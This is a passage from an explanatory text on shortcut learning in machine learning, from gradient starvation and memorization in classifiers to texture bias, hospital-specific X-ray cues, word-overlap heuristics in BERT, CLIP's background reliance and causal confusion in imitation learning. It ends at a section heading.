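Learning the easy feature first is harmful mainly because it keeps the network from learning the others, an effect called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed a general theory of the effect for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification.

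The cow and camel images, where the animal is always right and the background is right 90% of the time, can show the mechanism. The model is *f* = *w*ₛ*x*ₛ + *w*꜀*x*꜀, where the core feature *x*꜀ equals the label *y* (+1 or −1). The background *x*ₛ equals 3*y* in the matching images and −3*y* in the exceptions, so it is less reliable than the animal but three times as large. The loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where the margin *m* = *yf* is positive if the answer is right. The gradient from an image is proportional to *r* = 1/(1 + e^*m*), the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step changes the weights by

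$$\Delta w_c = 0.5\,(0.9\,r_{\text{match}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{exc}}), \qquad \Delta w_s = 1.5\,(0.9\,r_{\text{match}} - 0.1\,r_{\text{exc}})$$

Both weights start at zero, where every *r* is 0.5.

| After step | Background weight *w*ₛ | Core weight *w*꜀ | *r*, matching images | *r*, exceptions | Core weight if there were no background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
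| 2 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

In the first step, the core weight grows by 0.25, and nine tenths of that growth comes from the matching images. After that step, the background is already enough to classify those images correctly, so their *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.11. In the second step, the core weight grows by only 0.09, compared with 0.22 if there were no background. The exceptions still produce large gradients, but they are only a tenth of the data. The model misclassifies the exceptions until the twentieth step, whereas a model without the background would classify every image correctly after the first step.

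*Gradient Starvation* defines the effect by what happens at the end of training. Let *s*ᵢ be the strength of feature *i* in the data and *z*ⱼ* the trained network's response to feature *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. The paper proves that this happens in a wide network when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples. It also gives a demonstration with points in a plane, which form two interlocking crescents. When a straight line could not separate the crescents, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. A slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and standard regularization methods did not bring the curve back.

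*Gradient Starvation* proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)*f*² to the loss on each example. The penalty keeps the network from becoming very confident on images that the easy feature fits, so those images keep supplying gradients for other features. The researchers tested it on coloured digits like those described earlier, where shape again predicted the label 75% of the time. Colour predicted the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling and 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits.

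The network with the penalty had still learned colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it had also learned shape and was less confident about colour, so shape could determine its prediction when the two conflicted. On CelebA, a variant of the method raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. These results show that the training images contained a useful signal that ordinary training did not exploit. They are weaker evidence of how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers tuned it on the test environment in the digit experiment, and the CelebA variant has four settings to tune.

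### Why exceptions do not correct the model

In the worked example, the exceptions keep increasing the core weight until it exceeds the background weight, so longer training would fix the problem. But real networks often keep misclassifying the exceptions, even when people can classify every image by the core feature.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why classifiers rely on spurious attributes, using only tasks that ought to be easy. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label perfectly and a linear boundary can separate the classes by it, while the spurious attribute takes just two values and doesn't match the label in some examples. These conditions rule out the explanations that the core feature is too noisy or too complex. Linear classifiers still relied on the spurious attribute,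 and their accuracy with the correlation reversed fell steadily as the correlation in training grew stronger.

Part of the explanation is what Nagarajan and colleagues call a statistical skew. Gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the *max-margin* solution, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training image a margin of at least 1. In the worked example, that solution is *w*꜀ = 1 and *w*ₛ = 0, which ignores the background. But because matching images outnumber exceptions, training initially puts weight on the background and then approaches the max-margin solution very slowly, so any model trained for a finite time still relies partly on the background.

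The other part, the geometric skew, affects the max-margin solution itself. A classifier needs larger weights to fit many varied images of cows than to fit a few. Using the background reduces the weights needed for the large group of images whose backgrounds match their labels, and the classifier can fit the few exceptions in some other way with small weights. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious attribute in these easy tasks if both skews are absent.

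A model can easily fit an exception by memorizing it. Suppose there are ten training images, nine matching and one exception, with the same two features as before. Each image also has some details that occur in no other image, such as a particular stone or blade of grass, each with a value of 1. The max-margin solution then depends on how many of these details the model can use.

| Unique details per image | Contribution of the background | Contribution of the core feature | Margin on a new exception |
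|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.29 |

With 100 details per image, the background counts for more than five times as much as the animal. The model classifies the training exception correctly only because that image's own details add 1.29 to its margin. A new exception has different details, so the model misclassifies it. The model still classifies new matching images correctly, and its accuracy on an in-distribution test is 90%.

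Larger networks can use more such details, so increasing a network's size can make shortcut learning worse. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found on Waterbirds and CelebA that enlarging a network beyond the size at which it fits all the training data can improve its average accuracy but reduce its accuracy on the rarest groups, even when the loss gives those groups extra weight. The paper's explanation is that training favours solutions that memorize little. A model that uses the spurious attribute has to memorize only the exceptions, whereas a model that uses a noisy core feature has to memorize every image in which that feature is unclear, which may be a larger number of images.

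Shah and colleagues found the same combination of a shortcut and memorization. In one data set, they made the linear feature noisy, so that it was right 95% of the time, and left the slab features perfectly predictive. The networks scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data but only about 95% on new data. Further tests showed that the networks relied entirely on the noisy linear feature, so they must have memorized most of the training examples it got wrong. An extensive search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not change this result.

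### Is the large margin to blame?

Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so it continues to reward larger margins after the model has classified every training image correctly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) that this is a main cause of shortcut learning. They show that a linear model can fail to use the label even when the label is one of its inputs. The table above shows how this can happen, since its core feature is also a copy of the label. They propose controlling the margin with losses that discourage very large outputs, much as spectral decoupling does.

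Lim and colleagues reply that the drive for large margins cannot be the only cause. They prove that in linear networks, as the penalty on outputs grows stronger, the relative weights of the features approach those from squared-error training. Squared error has no such drive, because it penalizes outputs that are too large as well as too small. Yet by their formula, it still gives more influence to features of larger clusters. In a small experiment with a ReLU network and four clusters of points, the decision boundary under a strong penalty came close to the squared-error boundary, as the proof predicts.

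Hermann and colleagues' results support this reply, since they trained their networks with squared error and still found a strong shortcut bias. But the gains from spectral decoupling on CelebA suggest that controlling the margin can remove much of the problem in some cases. Both could be true if the loss determines how completely an easy feature displaces the others, while the data and the architecture determine which feature is easy.

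"Margin" has two meanings in this literature, which makes the theories look more opposed than they are. Shah and colleagues mean the distance from an example to the decision boundary. A network that uses one simple feature has a small margin in this sense, because a small change to that feature flips its answer. Morwani and colleagues mean the size of the output relative to the size of the weights, and they prove their result by showing that the one-feature network has the largest possible margin in that sense.

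### Architecture, data and batch size

Which features are easy to learn depends on the network. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) with Transformers (the architecture behind current language models). Each feature is a string of bits, and the network has to discover which half of the bits matter and whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Longer strings make a feature less available, and randomly flipping the answer in some examples makes it less predictive.

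Transformers handled noisy features better than the perceptrons did, but long ones worse. In one experiment, the inputs contained five short features that were right 60% of the time and a longer one that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures reached about 99.9% accuracy on the training data but generally failed to use the longer feature once it had ten or more bits. Perceptrons improved when Paren supplied fresh examples at every step, while Transformers often got worse. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

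More data did help when the perfect feature had less competition. In an experiment with two features of varying length and predictivity, both architectures learned to use the more predictive one in every case with 80,000 or more examples, provided the Transformers also trained for longer. The models therefore did not always favour the more available feature over the more predictive one. Unlike the cow images, which had no exceptions, these data included cases where the weaker feature was wrong. Larger datasets contained more of these cases, so memorizing all of them became harder.

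Batch size, the number of examples used in each update, also matters. Li and colleagues linked smaller batches to less reliance on colour in their experiments, and they explain the effect with evolutionary game theory. They treat each training example as a player that can push the network towards the core feature or the shortcut, with the reduction in its own loss as its payoff. A player gains most when others push in the same direction, so the game has two stable outcomes, one for each feature. Early in training the network has mostly learned the shortcut, so the shortcut is the safer choice for each player. In their analysis, training on all the data at once settles on the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches lets the players move to the core feature.

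The analysis assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each of the two features, and that each example pushes towards one or the other. Ordinary networks may not divide this way. Li and colleagues also found that random noise in the images increased reliance on colour, whereas randomness in the updates reduced it. They attribute this to the strength of each feature in the data. In a simplified model, a feature whose strength β is below the noise level σ barely appears in the leading patterns of the data. Above that level, the squared overlap between the feature and the nearest pattern is 1 − σ²/β², which is 0.75 for a feature twice as strong as the noise and 0.17 for one that is 10% stronger. Noise can therefore hide a faint core feature while a strong shortcut remains easy to learn.

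## Shortcuts found in image and text classifiers

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers built the spurious attribute into the data. With an ordinary classifier, researchers first have to find out whether there is a shortcut. They can change a single feature of the input and see whether the answer changes, test the model on data from a new site, or examine which parts of the input led to its answer.

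### Texture against shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), by Geirhos and another group of colleagues, tested convolutional networks (CNNs) on pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. The researchers made the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. They made five images for each pairing of shape and texture across 16 categories, and the two conflict in 1,200 of the 1,280 images.

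When people named either the shape or the texture category, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and AlexNet, an older network, 42.9%. The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer indicated the class. It then chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

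A conflict test shows which of two cues a network follows when they disagree, but the network might use both. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) therefore suppressed one cue at a time and measured how often people and ResNet-50 still recognized the object.

| Property suppressed | People | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Global shape (the overall form) | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| Local shape (small edges and contours) | 76.3% | 27.6% |
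| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% |

Losing local shape hurt the network far more than losing texture, and the paper concludes that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Both papers describe a network that depends on small-scale detail but disagree about which kind. People did almost as well without global shape, so the table doesn't show that they depend heavily on it either.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in 2026, shows another weakness of the conflict score. Five high-performing networks leaned slightly towards shape, classifying conflict images by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, but they got neither right in the remaining 38%. People asked to name the shape succeeded in 87% of trials. Unlike the networks, they were told which cue to report, but the networks would still reach only 62% if either answer counted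 as correct.

### Backgrounds and ink marks

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Classifiers were less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. Both sets of images had the same pasting artefacts, which could themselves lower accuracy, so the comparison controls for them.

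Classifiers trained on backgrounds alone also did much better than the 11% expected from guessing. When the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, a model misclassified up to about 88% of the images even though it recognized the objects by themselves. This is a worst case, and few users will encounter backgrounds chosen to mislead. Models that were more accurate on ordinary images tended to depend less on the background.

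Researchers can sometimes change one feature without editing the image. Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed 107 harmless moles before and after drawing on the surrounding skin with a surgical marker. A commercial skin-cancer classifier correctly cleared 84.1% of the unmarked moles but only 45.8% of the marked ones. Cropping out the marks raised the share cleared to 97.2%, so the ink accounts for the drop.

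### New hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained the pneumonia classifiers mentioned earlier on chest X-rays from two sources, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same sources but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

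Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. About 91% of the images with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one has an AUC of

$$\frac{1 + 0.91 - 0.20}{2} \approx 0.86$$

without looking at a single lung. The networks could easily have learned this rule, since a network trained to identify the source was right more than 99.9% of the time.

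A lower score in Indiana could also have come from differences in patients or labelling. To address this, Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one source as at the other. Training on this data improved results on new images with the same imbalance but not on images from Indiana, as expected if the network was using an image's source to predict pneumonia.

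The problem was even worse in classifiers for COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on such data. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

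To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative model to alter X-rays so that they looked positive or negative. It changed the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Moving such letters from one image to another also changed the classifier's output. These edits identified some of the cues behind the problem found in the new-hospital test.

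### Heatmaps and the horse tag

A heatmap colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It begins with the model's score for a class and passes that score back through the layers. If unit *i* has activation *aᵢ* and connects to unit *j* in the next layer with weight *w*ᵢⱼ, its share of the relevance *R* is, in the basic version,

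$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

For example, if two units contribute 8 and 2 to a score of 10, they receive relevances of 8 and 2. The relevances of the input pixels form the heatmap.

Thousands of heatmaps are too many to inspect closely, so Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank them, grouped similar ones into clusters and examined the clusters. In one cluster of horse pictures, most of the relevance was in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had a photographer's source tag. The classifier no longer recognized some of these horses after the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a sports car "horse" when they added the tag to the car's picture.

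The ordinary test did not reveal the shortcut because its horse pictures had tags too. The classifier used an older technique based on hand-designed image features. A deep network with nearly the same score on horses relied mostly on the horse and rider.

The horse tag was an easy case for a heatmap because it was small, stayed in one place and had no plausible connection with horses. A heatmap shows where a model found evidence but may not show what the evidence was. If the heatmap highlights the elephant's skin, the model could be using the skin's texture or the edges within it. The traces a particular camera leaves are spread across the whole picture, so a heatmap has no specific location to highlight.

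Some heatmaps also reveal little about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that several methods still produced similar-looking maps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted spurious signals in training images. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective at detecting these signals when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the signal was something like a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a model was using a signal when it was not.

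Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, reduce the guesswork by comparing three models. One is the model under examination. The second predicts the same label but learned from data balanced for a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and the third predicts that attribute. For each image, the method divides the three heatmaps into a grid and ranks the squares by importance, giving the vectors *u*, *w* and *v* respectively. It then removes from *u* and *v* whatever a linear function of *w* can explain and correlates the remainders:

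$$\rho_{\text{sc}} = \mathrm{corr}\left(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}\right)$$

A high value means that the examined model and the attribute model emphasize the same regions more than the balanced model explains. Clustering the maps can reveal several shortcuts in one dataset that an average over all images might hide. The clusters also helped Achara and colleagues find subsets with many errors. But the method works only for an attribute that someone already suspects and has labelled. A square can also contribute to a high correlation because both models emphasized it unusually little.

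### Auditing the data before training

Developers can check a dataset for possible shortcuts before training a model. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, assesses each recorded attribute of a medical dataset by its "utility" for predicting the label and its "detectability" in the image or text. These measures correspond roughly to predictivity and availability.

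According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, the highest-risk attributes in an image dataset were image height, image width and year of collection. In a set of health records used to study stigmatizing language by doctors, clinical specialty carried a higher risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. A developer who checked only demographic attributes would have missed these. This kind of audit can't assess attributes that nobody recorded. A high score shows that a shortcut is available, but the tests above are needed to determine whether a model uses it.

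### Word overlap in sentence inference

Natural language inference is the task of classifying whether one sentence guarantees the truth of a second. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models predict "yes" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. They built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs in which this rule and two stricter versions of it are right half the time. The table shows an example of each rule failing and the language model BERT's accuracy on pairs of that type.

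| Rule for answering "yes" | First sentence | Second sentence | BERT's accuracy when the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the first sentence | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| The words appear there as an unbroken string | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| The string is also a complete grammatical unit | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

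BERT had learned the task from MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 pairs, and scored 84% on MNLI's ordinary test. On HANS, it was almost always right when the rules gave the right answer. Its training data explain much of this reliance on the rules. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in which all the words overlapped and the answer was "yes", and only 261 in which they overlapped and it was not, so the overlap rule was right 89% of the time where it applied. BERT did far better on HANS after training on additional examples like those in HANS, which shows that its architecture had not prevented it from learning the distinction.

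In a follow-up, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On HANS pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

Larger language models do better on HANS, and they can do the task without being trained on MNLI. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a few examples in its prompt. It scored about 75% on HANS and 78% on MNLI, so most of the gap between the two was gone, although smaller models trained for the task scored higher on MNLI.

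*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested later models on six kinds of shortcut, including the three in HANS, and still found large drops in performance. Larger models were more likely to use the shortcuts when they answered directly. Asking a model to reason step by step first reduced the problem considerably, and many newer models do this by default. However, HANS has been public since 2019, so a current model's high score may partly reflect examples it saw in training. New sentences with unfamiliar constructions would make a better test.

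### Camera traces

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied cues that are much harder to see than a background or a source tag. These include the almost invisible traces that JPEG compression, sharpening or a particular camera leaves in the pixels. Such traces can predict what a picture shows because people photograph different subjects in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web images, for instance, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

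The researchers measured the effect on vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a representation for use in other tasks. They classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the representation. In one condition, images from the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all other images had a different one. The second condition reversed this. If compression did not affect the representation, accuracy would be the same in both conditions, so the difference measures how much compression interferes with recognition.

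Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet, were more sensitive than those trained on the usual 1,000 classes. Compression and class are also more strongly correlated in ImageNet-21k, with a Cramér's V (which ranges from 0 to 1) of 0.067, compared with 0.047 in the 1,000-class version. Both values are small, and the two datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that this correlation caused the difference in sensitivity.

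More convincing evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Stojnić and colleagues. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of its images that received that setting, while the rest got a random one. As the share rose, ResNet-50 became more sensitive to compression and less accurate on the original test images, but more accurate on test images compressed by the same scheme as the training images. It also became better at identifying camera makes and resizing, which the researchers had not manipulated, so it seems to have learned to use fine pixel patterns in general.

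With no correlation, the network could barely identify the compression, and did worse than a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that the original images contain a usable correlation. The result could also arise if random recompression taught the network to ignore compression.

They repeated the experiment with captions instead of class labels, using three sets of 6.4 million web images in which the link between camera settings and topic was strong, natural or weak. The strongest link produced the most interference and the worst recognition. Altering colours, blurring images and converting them to grey during training greatly reduced sensitivity to both compression and camera. Some developers may want to keep this sensitivity because it helps an encoder distinguish real photographs from generated ones.

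### Has scale ended the problem?

Larger models have come much closer to people in how much they rely on texture. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained a vision model with 22 billion parameters that classified by shape in 87% of its decisions on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22% for ResNet-50. This score is relative, though, and more direct tests of shape recognition have had mixed results.

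*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 models on pairs of images made from the same pieces in different arrangements, which might show two different animals. A model gets credit only if it recognizes both images, and local texture can't help it tell them apart. The best models were large transformers trained either without labels or on images with captions.

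*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested 50 people and more than 1,000 networks on everyday objects drawn only as scattered dots or short line segments. People did well even with few fragments. Most networks scored barely above chance, and only those trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human accuracy.

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a comparison of people with more than 200 networks in *iScience*. They altered 240 pictures from 48 categories to produce black silhouettes, patches of texture without an outline, and images filled with small copies of an object. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available, and that none matched the human pattern across all conditions. This is good evidence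 that networks and people still differ in ability, but less direct evidence of a shortcut, since a network that fails on a silhouette may still use shape in a normal photograph.

The strongest evidence that scale helps comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared it with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. The two models were equally accurate on ImageNet, although CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples.

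| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Photographs that a ResNet misclassified (ImageNet-A) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a similar network got wrong. The other rows don't have that problem and still show large gains. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) traced CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of its training images and found little benefit from the captions.

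Most of these tests target the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP learned from different data, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test around CLIP's errors. For each of 45 kinds of animal, their dataset, CounterAnimal, contains photographs with a common background and photographs with a background on which a CLIP model did much worse. One CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

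Other CLIP models had similar drops, even with different architectures and training data, though larger models and those trained on more carefully filtered data had smaller ones. Networks trained on ImageNet also had smaller drops. However, the researchers chose the backgrounds on which CLIP failed, which favours the ImageNet networks just as ImageNet-A favours CLIP, so the comparison doesn't establish that CLIP relies on backgrounds more overall. CLIP's drops do show that training on hundreds of millions of varied images left some background shortcuts in place.

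## Imitation learners that copy side effects of the expert's actions

Unlike a classifier's answers, a policy's actions affect what it observes next, so policies can fail in a way that classifiers can't. The observations in a recording of an expert follow from the expert's earlier actions, but once the policy takes control, they follow from its own. A correlation in the expert's data can therefore break as soon as the policy acts, even if the roads, the weather and the camera stay the same.

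### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One policy learns from images that include the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

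Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, in which the driver brakes ten times for 100 frames each. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, because the light lags the braking by one frame. The rule therefore makes 20 errors and is 99.8% accurate. It would score about the same on a held-out recording, but a car that starts with the light off and follows this rule never brakes.

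The causal graph explains why the light predicts braking so well. The previous observation and the previous action both influence the current observation. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is probably still there, and a driver who was braking has switched on the light. The graph has an arrow to the driver's next action from the pedestrian but not from the light. The light correlates with braking only because both depend on what happened a moment earlier.

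An experimenter could reveal this by switching the light on at random moments. The driver would brake at only 10% of those moments, the same share as in the whole recording above, compared with 99% of the recorded frames where the light is on. De Haan and colleagues call it *causal confusion* when a policy mistakes such a correlate for a cause of the expert's actions.

### Better predictions, worse control

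De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by showing policies the previous action. In MountainCar, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they added the previous action to the numbers the policy receives. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they printed a symbol for it on the screen. The comparison policies had the same architecture and demonstrations, but received random noise instead of the previous action in the first two tasks and saw the unaltered screen in the games.

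All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When they controlled the task themselves, the policies that didn't receive the previous action as input approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did receive it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had the lower loss on held-out demonstrations but also the lower reward.

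The researchers added the cue to these tasks themselves, but a driving policy gets a similar one whenever it receives a history of observations. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang, Devin and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with or without information about the car's recent path.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
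| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove only about half as far. Interventions and collisions varied a good deal, but the policy without history did better on all three driving measures.

Statistical tests on the recordings may not identify the true causes. De Haan and colleagues tried one on MountainCar that checks whether each input adds information about the expert's action once the previous observation and action are known. On their own, the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits about the action, and the nuisance input carried 0.65. Given the previous observation and action, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, so the test would identify none of them as a cause. The car's current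 state adds almost nothing because the previous state and action already determine it.

### The copycat problem

A policy can learn to repeat the expert's previous action even without a dashboard light that reveals it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that two successive frames are often enough to work out what the expert just did. In their example, a driver at a red traffic light brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes. But if the policy controlled the car, it would never leave the traffic light, because its own previous action would always be to brake.

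Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it to occur when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observations reveal past actions. To test for it, they trained policies on six simulated robots, showing each policy the joint positions in the last two frames but not the velocities. They then trained a small network to predict each of the expert's actions from the nine before it, and did the same for the learned policy's actions.

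The learned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. The squared prediction error was about 8 times smaller on Hopper, 5 times smaller on the two-legged Walker2d and 38 times smaller on Humanoid. Tasks with a larger gap tended to have lower rewards. One Walker2d robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah robots never started to move.

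Predictable actions do not prove copying, since a robot that has fallen over may also repeat actions. Wen and colleagues also made a more direct measurement on Hopper, trying to recover the previous action from the current one with and without access to the policy's representation. Access to the representation reduced the squared error by a factor of 13, so it contained much information about the previous action that the current action did not.

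### Searching over masks

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, and then to find out which subset works best. A *mask* *G* is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some inputs and hides the others. The policy receives the masked observation together with the mask:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each input is multiplied by its entry in the mask. During training, the mask is random for each example, so a single network learns how to act with the light visible, with it hidden, and with every other combination. The demonstrations alone cannot show which of these policies will work, so the second stage runs them:

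1. Draw a mask, at first uniformly at random.
2. Run the policy with that mask for one episode and record its return, the sum of its rewards.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the return from the mask, with one weight per input.
4. Draw the next mask with a preference for inputs with high weights, and repeat.
5. Keep the mask with the highest predicted return.

Suppose the only inputs are the pedestrian and the brake light. The policy's return is 10 with the pedestrian alone, 2 with both, 1 with the light alone and 1 with neither. Including the pedestrian raises the average return from 1 to 6, so its weight is 5. Including the light lowers the average from 5.5 to 1.5, so its weight is −4. The search therefore keeps the pedestrian and hides the light.

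A second version of the search uses an expert instead of rewards. It runs a mixture of the masked policies to collect situations and selects those in which the policies disagree most, much as DivDis does with images. The expert says what to do in the selected situations, and the search scores each mask by how well its policy matches the expert's answers.

On MountainCar and Hopper, searching by return found the true causes and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. It also improved performance on all three Atari games, where expert queries were ineffective. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy in the environment until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. On Hopper, GAIL reached a similar reward to searching by return but needed about 1,500 episodes.

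The method's main limits come from the number of possible masks, which doubles with every input. De Haan and colleagues compressed each Pong frame into 30 numbers and each UpNDown frame into 50, which gives about a billion masks for Pong and about 10¹⁵ for UpNDown. The linear regression avoids testing them all, but it cannot capture the effect of an input that helps only in combination with another. The network must also learn to act under a huge number of different masks.

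Second, each input should represent a separate factor, a property called *disentanglement*. If one number mixes the position of the ball with the printed action, no mask can keep one and hide the other. De Haan and colleagues tested this by rotating the MountainCar inputs so that every number mixed several factors. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when they used returns to search for the mask, and from −140 to −165 when they used expert queries.

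Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that disentanglement is unnecessary. They applied the mask search to a simulated two-armed robot that passes a cube from one arm to the other. An ordinary policy did much worse after they removed six irrelevant cubes from the scene, and the mask search greatly reduced this drop. Their proof allows the inputs to influence one another, but this does not solve the problem in the rotation test. When every input contains part of a true cause, the correct mask keeps every input, along with any nuisance features mixed into it.

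### Asking the expert or hiding the history

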